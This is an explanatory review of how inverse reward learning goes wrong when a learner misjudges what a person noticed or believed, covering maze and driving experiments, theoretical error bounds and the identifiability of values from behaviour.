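The joint learner did well partly because it started with a generous 50% chance that Alice overlooks the doors. A learner guided by the ideal model of construal might start much lower. If it starts at 1%, its probability for the bakery is only 0.18 after the first round of trips, so it makes the same mistake as the reward-only learner. That probability rises to 0.55 after the second round and 0.93 after the third. A poor starting estimate of how often people overlook things slows the joint learner, but it recovers because the true explanation was among those it considered.

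The learner recovers only if it assumes that Alice's construal stays the same from trip to trip. If it instead assumes a separate one-in-ten chance of an oversight on each trip, as the learner at the curb did, each trip favors fast food by about 2.5 to one. After five trips, the odds favor the wrong answer by over a hundred to one.

This learner represents construals, but it wrongly assumes that they vary independently from trip to trip, when Alice's does not. The evidence that people are slow to switch representations suggests that a learner should allow for some persistence, but assuming that a construal never changes would be equally wrong. A better model would let the chance of an oversight on one trip depend on what happened on the previous trip.

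The list of candidate construals may also omit the right one. The joint learner will then settle on the best of the wrong explanations, just as the reward-only learner does. Alice's story needs only two construals, but each of Ho and colleagues' mazes had seven obstacles that a planner could include or leave out. That gave 128 combinations, and they computed a plan for every one. If there were twenty buildings that Alice might not realize are unlocked, there would be over a million combinations. Rane and colleagues say that in their own maze experiments they knew in advance which features people might overlook, and that real situations have countless more.

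### Trips that cannot settle the question

Now suppose the data contain only one trip to each closed city, and Alice gets fast food both times. The four probabilities in the table become 0.01, 1, 0.81 and 1, and the joint learner's probability that she prefers the bakery is 1.01 / 2.82 = 0.36. The wrong answer is now more probable because the learner still assigns some probability to her having noticed the doors, and in that case the trips are good evidence that she likes fast food.

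With more trips of the same kind, the learner becomes surer that Alice overlooks the doors, and the probability it assigns to the bakery rises, reaching 0.43 after ten trips but never passing 0.5. Someone who thinks there is only one place to get coffee will go there whatever she prefers, so once the learner is convinced that Alice thinks this, it can't learn anything about her taste from her trips.

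*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives a standard definition of the statistical term for this problem. One part of a model is *nonidentifiable* if, given the rest, the data don't change our beliefs about it. Alice's preference fits this definition if we take it as given that she overlooks the doors. The learner's estimate of 0.5 is then just its starting assumption. If it had started by assuming that 70 percent of people prefer the bakery, regardless of what they notice, it would have ended up at 0.7.

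The joint learner ends up with the right amount of uncertainty. The reward-only learner already assigns 99 percent probability to fast food after two trips, and each further pair of trips multiplies the odds by 81. It also correctly predicts that Alice will get fast food, so checking its predictions against the data would not expose the error here, although it would have in the three-city case.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar problem. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which she enjoys boring work will predict her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes her goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, may predict her behavior less accurately.

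A single visit to the bakery in the open city, where both places look reachable, moves the joint learner's odds toward nine to one in the bakery's favor, however many closed-city trips it has observed. The reward-only learner would treat the same visit as a slip. Joint inference therefore needs observations from varied situations, including some in which the person believes she has a choice. More cities with hidden courtyards would not help, even if their streets, distances and prices differed.

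Records of real behavior may not contain such situations. Rane and colleagues warn against assuming that people who don't apply for federal financial support aren't interested, because some who are eligible don't know about it. For someone in that position, each year is like another closed city. Twenty years without an application would not show whether she wants the money, but what she does in the first year after learning about it might.

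## What have experiments with simulated planners and people shown?

Rane and colleagues tested their argument with a set of mazes modeled on Alice's city. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several dark blue blocks, each three squares by three. Some blocks have light blue notches that a traveler can walk through, as Alice could have walked through the unlocked buildings. The design is based on the notched mazes of Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, who had found that people often miss the shortcuts in them.

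Four simulated demonstrators each went through three mazes, producing twelve paths. Two preferred the pink goal and two the yellow. In each pair, one planned with the notches and the other treated every block as solid. The reward-only learner assumed all four knew about the notches, while the joint learner used inverse construal and considered both possibilities.

The hard case is the demonstrator who prefers the pink goal but overlooks the notches. She goes to pink in the one maze where she can reach it without using them, and to yellow in the other two. The reward-only learner inferred with high confidence that she prefers yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred that she prefers pink. Both learners were right about the other three demonstrators.

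This result was largely expected, since it follows the same pattern as Alice's three trips. But the learners had more evidence in the mazes, because they saw whole paths and not just destinations. Whatever the destination, a long detour around a block is evidence that the traveler didn't know she could walk through it. The reward-only learner saw the same detours but could explain them only as noise.

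The joint learner's task was also easy, because it only had to choose between two hand-specified construals, and every demonstrator had planned with one of them.

### People judging the same paths

Rane and colleagues then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people. The participants answered two true-or-false questions about each demonstrator: whether she realized she could walk through notches, and whether she preferred pink to yellow. The last column gives the share who got the preference right.

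| Demonstrator | Reward-only learner | Joint learner | People who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | Right | Right | 99% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | Wrong | Right | 70% |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | Right | Right | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | Right | Right | 98% |

Rane and colleagues also report that people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and at 0.757 with the reward-only learner's. These correlations appear to rest on only four data points, one for each demonstrator, so they are weak evidence of a close quantitative match. The reported p-values, 0.029 and 0.242, are consistent with four data points, since a correlation's p-value is then one minus the correlation.

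We can recover both correlations from the table. If each person scores 1 for "prefers pink" and −1 for "prefers yellow", the averages for the four demonstrators, from top to bottom, are 0.98, 0.40, −0.96 and −0.96. A model that gave the right answer every time with complete confidence would score 1, 1, −1 and −1, which correlates with those averages at 0.970. Changing its second answer to −1 lowers the correlation to 0.757. So the two correlations only repeat that one learner got the hard case right and the other got it wrong. They also don't show that the joint learner seems to have been nearly certain in a case where 30 out of 100 people disagreed with it.

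The conference version by Rane and colleagues includes a more informative comparison, between the two demonstrators who overlook the notches. Both go to the yellow goal in the two mazes where pink seems out of reach, so they differ only in the remaining maze. About 70 people said the first demonstrator preferred pink, and about two said the second did. Most participants evidently gave the remaining maze more weight than the other two combined, but the reward-only learner did not.

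Participants might not have done this unprompted. They had read in the instructions that notches can be hard to see and that a traveler might not be paying attention to them. They had also read that each traveler always picks her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it. Given that rule, participants could solve the hard case without thinking about notches, because the traveler went to pink when both goals were plainly open to her and so must prefer pink.

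Rane and colleagues describe people as "highly adept at reasoning about construals", which seems generous given that 30% answered a true-or-false question incorrectly after reading a rule that settles it. The study shows that most people can allow for a traveler's oversight once someone has mentioned the possibility, but not how often they think of it themselves or how well they would reason if the traveler might have missed twenty things instead of one.

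### What people leave out when they plan

The joint learner's assumption about demonstrators is useful only if real people also plan with simplified representations. The main evidence that they do comes from maze experiments by Ho and colleagues. People reported being more aware of the obstacles that were worth representing according to value-guided construal, and they remembered those obstacles better.

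People might remember an obstacle simply because they looked at it or passed it, rather than because they considered it while planning. Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments to test this. In the first, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as an earlier participant had studied them, but did an unrelated task. In the second, 80 people collected "breadcrumbs" laid along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. Both groups then took the same memory test as the planners. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these two groups remembered.

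In another version, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them. This let the researchers record planning as it happened, without relying on people's memory. The model predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them.

A more serious objection is that people may just start imagining a route and notice whatever gets in the way, without choosing a simplified representation. Ho and colleagues included two search procedures of this general kind among their rival predictors, and value-guided construal performed well against them on all nine measures.

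Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) have since built a stronger alternative, described in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. A planner can hardly determine what is safe to ignore without first considering it, and their model avoids this problem by starting with an almost empty representation. It simulates a step, checks a little way ahead for anything it might run into, adds that to the representation, and gradually drops things it no longer needs.

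Chen and colleagues reanalyzed all nine earlier planning experiments. In the two with hidden obstacles, their model's predictions correlated with people's mouse movements at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. On a memory test, the two models performed almost equally well, at 0.95 and 0.93.

In both models, people simplify, so the dispute doesn't challenge the basic premise of inverse construal, but it does affect what a learner should expect people to miss. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, and an obstacle blocks one of them further on. Under value-guided construal, a good planner represents the obstacle because it affects which route is best. In Chen and colleagues' model, she represents it only if she happened to imagine that route first. Two people with the same goal and the same view could then have different construals by chance, and a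 learner that relied on value-guided construal would underestimate how often this happens.

People also have habits of attention. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues tracked the eyes of 35 people while they planned, and found that their awareness came closer to the ideal when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. Some people tended to favor one side even when the relevant obstacles were spread evenly. The strength of this tendency in one kind of maze correlated at 0.88 with its strength in the other. A learner might therefore be able to estimate a person's habits once and reuse the estimate, even if the person's construal changes from task to task.

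There is also some evidence from outside mazes. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes a causal-learning task in which 70 people chose how detailed their observations should be. They chose medium detail in 43% of decisions, fine detail in 38% and coarse detail in 19%. Medium detail was enough for the goal, and people shifted toward it over time. Those who used it more achieved more goals. It is unclear whether a given person did better on the tasks where they used it more, because that effect was positive but statistically unreliable.

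Most of what people ignore in these experiments can be safely ignored. If ignoring an obstacle doesn't change someone's route, a learner is unlikely to misjudge where she wanted to go. The error that Rane and colleagues describe occurs only when people ignore something that matters, and the best evidence that they do comes from the work on notched blocks.

Mark Ho's article for the psychology society SPSP describes an older example, a classic experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker. Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People often miss this, although they accept the answer at once when they hear it. The people who miss it have the concept of a box that can hold up a candle, but they are thinking of this box as a container for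 tacks. An observer who assumed they had seen the solution would have to conclude that they didn't much want the candle on the wall.

### Drivers who ignore ice

In the experiments with people, researchers knew the goal and studied what participants represented. Inferring values instead requires working backward from what someone did. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* does part of this by estimating, from a driver's movements, which things she tends to ignore.

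The first test uses a small grid. A simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching her destination, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice costs nothing in itself, but on ice the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. Before setting off, the driver settles on a construal C, a subset of the objects on the road, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) + H(C))

V(C) is the value of the construal, as before. The new term, H(C), represents her habits by adding a fixed weight for every patch of ice, cone or parked car in the construal. A driver from North Dakota might have a positive weight for ice, while a driver from southern California might have a negative one.

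The researchers first tested whether ordinary IRL could explain behavior without accounting for concept mismatch. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice. They gave IRL the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, with a further bonus for ice between two cones. It could also adjust how noisy the driver's choices were and how heavily she discounted the future. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes never reached her destination.

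This shows that adjusting rewards and noise can't always compensate for a wrong assumption about attention. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately searched for a scenario where IRL would fail. The result also depends on which rewards IRL was allowed to use. If it had been allowed a separate reward for every move from every square, it could have matched how often the driver made each move. That would arguably be worse, because the learner would fit the driver's behavior very well while wrongly inferring that the driver likes certain patches of ice.

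The researchers also tested whether the habits themselves can be recovered. They simulated 1,000 drivers with randomly chosen weights between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trips by each. From the trips alone, their method recovered the weights for cones and ice fairly well, but it did worse with parked cars, the most dangerous of the three to ignore.

The reason is that high stakes can outweigh a driver's habit of overlooking parked cars. Suppose that overlooking a certain parked car would lower her expected reward by 100 points. If her weight for parked cars is −20, including the car in her construal has a net advantage of 79 points, after subtracting one point for representing it. If her weight is −50, the advantage is 49 points. The odds that she includes the car grow exponentially with this advantage, so she notices it practically every time in both cases, and her trips look the same.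 A learner can't distinguish a mildly careless driver from a very careless one until it has data from a situation where they behave differently.

The last test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The researchers picked scenes in which one car interacts closely with others, for instance by merging or changing lanes. They replaced that car's driver with a trained program that could see only one other vehicle at a time. They reliably recovered the attention habits of 215 such simulated drivers, using 80 trips, or about twelve minutes of driving, from each.

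Limiting each construal to one vehicle kept the number of construals manageable. Each driver also kept the same construal for the whole trip, so she could not start noticing a car she had been ignoring.

In all these tests the learner knew the driver's true rewards, so it did not have to separate their effects from those of her attention. The Waymo scenes used real traffic, but the researchers simulated the drivers under study with the same kind of model they then used to interpret the drivers' behavior. This is a sensible first check, because a method that failed it would be useless. The researchers call a test on human behavior an important next step, and by late 2026 no such test with human drivers seems to have appeared.

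The existing maze data include both people's routes and their reports of what they noticed, but people who had noticed quite different things often moved in much the same way. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that their participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds, without straying far from the best route. A useful test would need tasks more like the notched blocks, in which missing something changes where a person ends up.

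## How large can the error get?

The reward-only learner in the mazes got one demonstrator's preference exactly backwards, but Rane and colleagues designed that case to show that this could happen. It doesn't show how large an error a wrong construal can cause in general, or whether a learner that gets someone's construal nearly right will also get her values nearly right. Several theorems address these questions, and at first they seem to contradict each other.

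### A limit on lost reward

For the possible harm, Rane and colleagues cite a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. An expert and a learner act in two environments that have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition dynamics. The learner records how often the expert visits each state. It then looks for a policy that produces the same visits in its own environment and is otherwise as random as possible. Viano and colleagues compare the reward this policy earns, by the expert's true reward function, with what the learner would have earned if the expert had acted in the learner's own environment. The gap is at most

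γ Rmax / (1 − γ)² × d(T, T̃)

Here γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Rmax is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative, in any state. For one action in one state, the distance between the two dynamics is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each next state, and d is the largest such sum over all states and actions. It is 0 if the dynamics are identical and 2 if some action leads to entirely different states. The term 1 − γ is squared because an error can occur at many steps and the consequences of each one can last for many more.

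If γ is 0.9 and Rmax is 1, the bound is 90 times the distance. Suppose Alice wrongly thinks a door is locked. She expects pushing it to leave her on the street, but it would take her inside, so the distance is 2 and the bound is 180. But the total discounted reward can only range from −10 to 10, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The bound is therefore nine times the largest possible difference between two policies, which is 20.

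With these numbers, the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.22. If someone treats a one-in-ten risk as zero, like the woman at the curb, the distance is 0.2 and the bound is 18 out of a possible 20. If γ is 0.99, the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.02, so she can't misjudge any risk by much more than one percentage point. Since d depends only on the largest difference, it is the same whether she makes an error of that size in one place or throughout the city.

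The bound therefore helps little with missed doors. It is more useful for working out how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment needs to be, a use that Viano and colleagues suggest.

They also describe the bound as tight. In their example, the expert makes one choice, which normally leads to a reward of 1 at every later step but sometimes to −1 at every later step. The learner's environment does not have this risk. With γ at 0.9, the gap is nine times the distance, a tenth of what the bound allows. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can reach the bound.

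The actual gap can come close to the bound, though, if the risk recurs. Suppose the expert earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a permanent state worth −1. The learner's environment is safe, but the learner can enter the bad state on purpose, and it sometimes does so to match the expert's visits. The distance is 0.02, the bound is 1.8, and the actual gap is about 1.65.

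Unlike Viano's expert, who acts in the other environment, Alice acts in the real one and is only mistaken about it. If a learner in the same city copies how often she visits each place, it will do exactly as well as she does, so it loses only what she loses by overlooking the doors. A bound of the same form covers this case, with a constant at most twice as large. A learner can do worse than Alice if it infers a reward function from her trips and acts on that. For example, a robot guide might lead her past a bakery she would have found by herself.

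Viano and colleagues also propose a more cautious learner, which plans against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In their grid-based tests, the standard learner earned less reward as the mismatch grew. The cautious one was less affected, though it sometimes did slightly worse when there was little mismatch. Covering a given mismatch requires the opponent to be in control for a share of the time equal to half the distance. Viano and colleagues tested shares of up to 20%, but a missed door would require 100%.

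### When a better model gives better values

Lost reward is an indirect measure of whether the learner has understood someone's values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in the inferred reward function itself. The reward function is described by numerical parameters, and the learner chooses the parameters that make the observed behavior most probable under its behavioral model. The reward error is the squared distance between these parameters and the true ones. The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and those the model predicts.

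Their first theorem shows that a learner can get a person's rewards badly wrong even when its model of that person's behavior is almost right. For any task with continuous actions, any behavioral model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like and whose most likely actions are the observed ones. The learner's squared error about that person's rewards is more than half of the largest possible.

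In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees a single choice, say 0.37. People with one extreme taste are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.37. The window is so narrow that this difference hardly changes the overall probabilities. But anyone who knew about the difference would take the choice as almost conclusive evidence of that taste, and the learner doesn't know about it.

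Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because one has to design her around the data. She also has little in common with someone who overlooks a door.

Their second theorem gives a condition under which small model errors are harmless:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The average is over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Under this assumption, the logarithm of any action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c, so it can have only one peak and no flat stretches. Hong and colleagues give the example that making chocolate ice cream more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation task where the assumption fails.

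The assumption also fails for Alice in the closed cities. Her trips there don't depend on what she prefers, so the graph is flat and c is zero. The theorem might still hold under a weaker assumption about the average over all her trips, in which case a trip in the open city would help. But if the learner sees only trips in closed cities, the average is flat too.

Even where the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees a small reward error only if the model error is small. A learner that knows Alice prefers the bakery, but thinks she has noticed the doors, gives her trip to the fast food restaurant a probability of 0.1. The divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, while for an accurate model it would be close to zero. Alice's case is compatible with the theorem because the model error is too large for the theorem to guarantee a small reward error.

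Hong and colleagues also work out what false beliefs about the dynamics do to the model error. The average model error is at most

2 |A| Rmax / (1 − γ)² × d(T, T̃)

where |A| is the number of actions and d is the same distance as before. With four actions, and γ and Rmax as above, the limit is 800 times the distance. The model error in such a task can't exceed about 21, because the model never gives an action a probability much below one in two billion. This limit is therefore informative only for distances below about 0.03.

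Their simulations are more encouraging than these figures. In one set, a traveler on a grid can stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal. The learner has to infer how much the goal is worth to her. She moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time but underestimates this risk, so she heads for the goal when the waypoint would be the better choice. As her belief became less accurate, the learner's error grew, but less than in proportion to the model error. The same false belief also caused larger reward errors in some layouts than in others. The amount it changed her behavior predicted the reward error better than its inaccuracy did.

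Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines' power.

They then collected flights from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the program trained on human flights. As the mixture came closer to human behavior, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved.

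This is useful evidence that real mistakes need not be as damaging as the first theorem allows. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which a designer doesn't have. Real improvements might correct one mistake and leave another that had been canceling it out. These experiments also had only one unknown number to infer, the worth of the goal or the position of the pad, and people's values are presumably more complicated.

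### How one percentage point can reverse a preference

Skalse and Abate (2023) set a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a behavioral model robust to a mistake if a learner that makes the mistake is still guaranteed, given unlimited data, to find a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order or, on a looser definition, have the same best policies. The Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong value of β, which sets how reliably the person picks better actions. But none of the standard models is robust to wrong transition dynamics, even on the looser definition.

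Skalse and Abate thought that nearly correct dynamics would presumably give nearly correct results, but they later showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not guaranteed. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is 0 if the reward functions rank policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one.

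Their theorem applies to any model in which behavior depends on the expected reward of each action and not on how that reward is divided among the possible outcomes. This includes all the standard models. If the assumed dynamics differ at all from the ones the person planned with, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

Suppose that, at the curb, a safe step is now worth 91 to the woman, a collision −909, and staying back 0. The step is safe 90% of the time, but she thinks it is safe 91% of the time. By her estimate, stepping forward is worth 0.91 × 91 − 0.09 × 909 = 1, so she does it. Its true value to her is 0.90 × 91 − 0.10 × 909 = −9. A learner that uses the true figure, and attributes the same belief to her, will infer that a 90% chance of a safe step is worth the risk by her values, when it is not. A smaller misjudgment can have the same effect if the stakes are higher.

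The theorem therefore relies on cases where large gains and losses almost cancel out, so that a tiny change in probability is enough to change which outweighs the other. Most decisions are not like this, but some medical and financial ones might be.

### Why the results differ

The last example is also consistent with the bound from Viano and colleagues, which grows with the largest reward. The woman's loss of 9 is about 1% of the largest reward, 909. Skalse and Abate compare the loss with the difference between the best and worst policies. Her only options are worth 0 and −9, so by their standard her loss is the largest possible.

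Skalse and Abate's first objection to Hong and colleagues depends on a similar difference. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.01, and the learner infers that she prefers coffee by 0.01. The squared distance is tiny, but the learner will bring her the wrong drink every time. Conversely, doubling all her rewards can produce a large squared distance without changing any of her choices. Skalse and Abate are right that this makes squared distance a poor general measure, but a tiny distance is sensible for the tea drinker, who hardly minds getting coffee.

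Hong and colleagues chose this measure because a designer may not know where a robot will use its learned reward function. They note that some environments would magnify even small disagreements. For the same reason, a small squared distance is not very reassuring.

Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, when there are usually many, and don't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Alice's closed-city trips violate both assumptions, and it is realistic for someone to think she has only one option.

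However, a single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail Skalse and Abate's test, even if it works well for almost all others. They acknowledge this and suggest considering only reward functions that are reasonably likely. If we could rule out finely balanced choices with enormous stakes, for instance, we would no longer have to consider the woman's case. But a designer who rules out too much may exclude the person's true values.

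For slight misjudgments of probability, the experiments by Hong and colleagues are probably the better guide to what usually happens, while Skalse and Abate show how little a designer can guarantee. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioral models can cause large errors but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Designers can't count on a learner to make these improvements by itself. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a learner that relies only on a preference for the simplest overall explanation can't reliably learn both a person's rewards and her way of choosing from the same data.

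Missing a door or failing to notice a bike lane is more than a slight misjudgment. The learner inferred the opposite of Alice's actual preference because it was completely wrong about what she thought she could do, even though the stakes were ordinary and the case was not finely balanced.

### Knowing the construal may not be enough

Even a learner that knows exactly how someone construed a situation can go wrong when it applies her values to the real one. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. Suppose a woman believes that when she heads right, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work in the same way. Here are two reward functions she might have, with invented numbers:

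| Move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, heading right is worth 1 on average under both reward functions, so she would behave the same way with either. If the floor is actually dry and a robot always moves straight, it should go right under the first and left under the second. The robot can't tell from her behavior which reward function is hers, even if it knows precisely what she believes about the floor.

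More generally, Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of behavior, even when correct, can guarantee that a learned reward function will have the right optimal policies under different dynamics. This affects inverse construal because the learner must apply the rewards it infers in the real world. The joint learner avoided the problem with Alice because it considered only rewards for reaching a destination, and coffee from the bakery is just as good if she gets there through an unlocked building. It would have had more trouble if she might also have cared about the route.

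Another approach is to keep every reward function that might be right. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. Someone sets a limit on how far each demonstrator's behavior could fall short of the best possible, and the learner keeps the reward functions under which nobody exceeds their limit. Kim and colleagues assume that all the demonstrators act in the same known environment, and they don't study false beliefs about it, but one could treat Alice's oversight as a shortfall of this kind.

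If Alice's limit is zero, her closed-city trips rule out any preference for the bakery. A generous limit allows a preference for either the bakery or fast food. Setting the limit well requires knowing how much Alice loses by overlooking the doors, which depends on how much she prefers the bakery.

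## Is concept mismatch a different error from a wrong model of human rationality?

How well a person plans is separate from how complete her picture of the situation is. Alice treats every building in the city as solid and takes the best route on her mental map. A friend might know about every unlocked door and still choose a poor route. A learner that gets Alice's mental map wrong has a concept mismatch. If it gets the friend's planning wrong, its error is *rationality misspecification*, a wrong assumption about how well, or by what procedure, a person turns goals and beliefs into choices.

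Either error can lead the learner to the wrong reward function, and behavior alone may not show which one it has made. Take a single trip in one of the closed cities, where the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building. Alice goes to the fast food restaurant instead. There are at least three explanations:

- She prefers fast food.
- She prefers the bakery but overlooks the unlocked building.
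- She prefers the bakery and knows the building is unlocked, but she plans only a few turnings ahead and the bakery is further away than that.

All three predict the trip equally well, but a guide should leave Alice alone in the first case, mention the door in the second, and work out the route for her in the third.

### Any reward function fits any behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. The learner has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce her behavior, and the paper assumes the learner knows her policy and environment perfectly.

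Every reward function still fits her policy, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces that policy anyway. The learner can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could have lost.

Results of this kind usually go away once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function, and they show that it doesn't help here. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer:

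- Alice wants nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she never looks beyond her next action.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.

Her behavior also fits an explanation in which her reward function is reversed and she pursues it as badly as possible. This explanation is only a few symbols longer than the true one, so we can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite by favoring simpler explanations.

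These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. Their example is an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of the participants would have to include how strong this effect was for each person, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

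We can easily dismiss the absurd explanations if we assume people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it defines what counts as acting reasonably and we can't derive it from observations. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want. But a general assumption of competence doesn't help much in choosing among the three explanations of Alice's trip, because all of them are ordinary.

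### What if only her beliefs can be wrong?

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the real dynamics, and they count false beliefs among the human limitations that the planner has to capture. So if Alice's behavior depends on a reward function, a construal and a way of planning, we can treat the last two as a single planner. Separating them gives the learner more to find out but no more data, so every reward function still fits her behavior.

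Suppose the learner knows that the person plans flawlessly and is unsure only about her construal. The original theorem doesn't cover this case, because it relies on being able to choose any planner. But the learner is no better off if her construal can be anything at all. For any reward function that values some states more than others, she could believe that whatever she actually does leads to the best state and that anything else leads to the worst. Her behavior would then be optimal given those beliefs. These beliefs are also easy to write down once we know her policy, so favoring simple explanations doesn't rule them out.

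An example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows how this can happen with fairly sensible beliefs. A woman playing poker against Bob has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his manner that he will. Her call is reasonable in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

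The construals that Ho and colleagues studied are much more limited, because in them a person can't make up new causes and effects. For example, if both places are on the street, as in the open city, overlooking an unlocked building can't explain why someone who prefers fast food would go to the bakery.

A useful theorem about construals would therefore need to specify which ones are possible, how likely each is, and how well the person plans under the one she adopts. It could then establish which records of behavior would identify her rewards. The joint learner of Rane and colleagues succeeded partly because it was given the answers to these questions in advance.

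### Modeling the flaw, or learning it

The most direct approach is to list the likely flaws and infer them along with the rewards. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modeled people who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. One of their characters would rather eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop. She goes that way and buys a doughnut if she doesn't foresee the temptation, and takes a longer route if she does. A learner that allows only for random slips might conclude that she likes doughnuts best in the first case and enjoys walking in the second. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain choices like these, their explanations also included systematic failings as well as tastes.

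This model distinguishes ignorance from temptation, but it can detect only the flaws on its list. Reddy, Dragan and Levine estimated people's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known goals, without needing a list of specific mistakes about physics, and then used those beliefs to interpret behavior on new tasks. This helped in simulations and in a small study with people. But the method assumes that people otherwise act almost optimally on their beliefs, so it would tend to mistake bad planning for false beliefs about physics.

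Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). One version used some tasks with known rewards, and another started from a nearly optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behavior. Learning the planner could make the inferred rewards more accurate than assuming the wrong bias did. But they used a neural network to approximate the planner, and the approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

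Modeling a person's bias correctly can matter a great deal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and compared learners that knew the bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The Boltzmann learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its starting assumptions. A learner that knew the bias could do better than it would have done with a perfectly rational person, because the bias may make someone act differently under reward functions that would all lead a rational person to act the same way.

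Freedman and colleagues found a similar range of outcomes for wrong option sets. Some mistakes about a person's options did no harm on average, and others led the robot to believe the opposite of the truth. The shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts is an example of the option-set problem, though she may have chosen well between the packets she saw.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program on examples of behavior labeled with the true reward function, instead of modeling people. In simulated robot tasks, the program could infer rewards even from very poor demonstrations. The labels replace the normative assumptions, so with real people, someone would have to decide what the demonstrators wanted before training could start.

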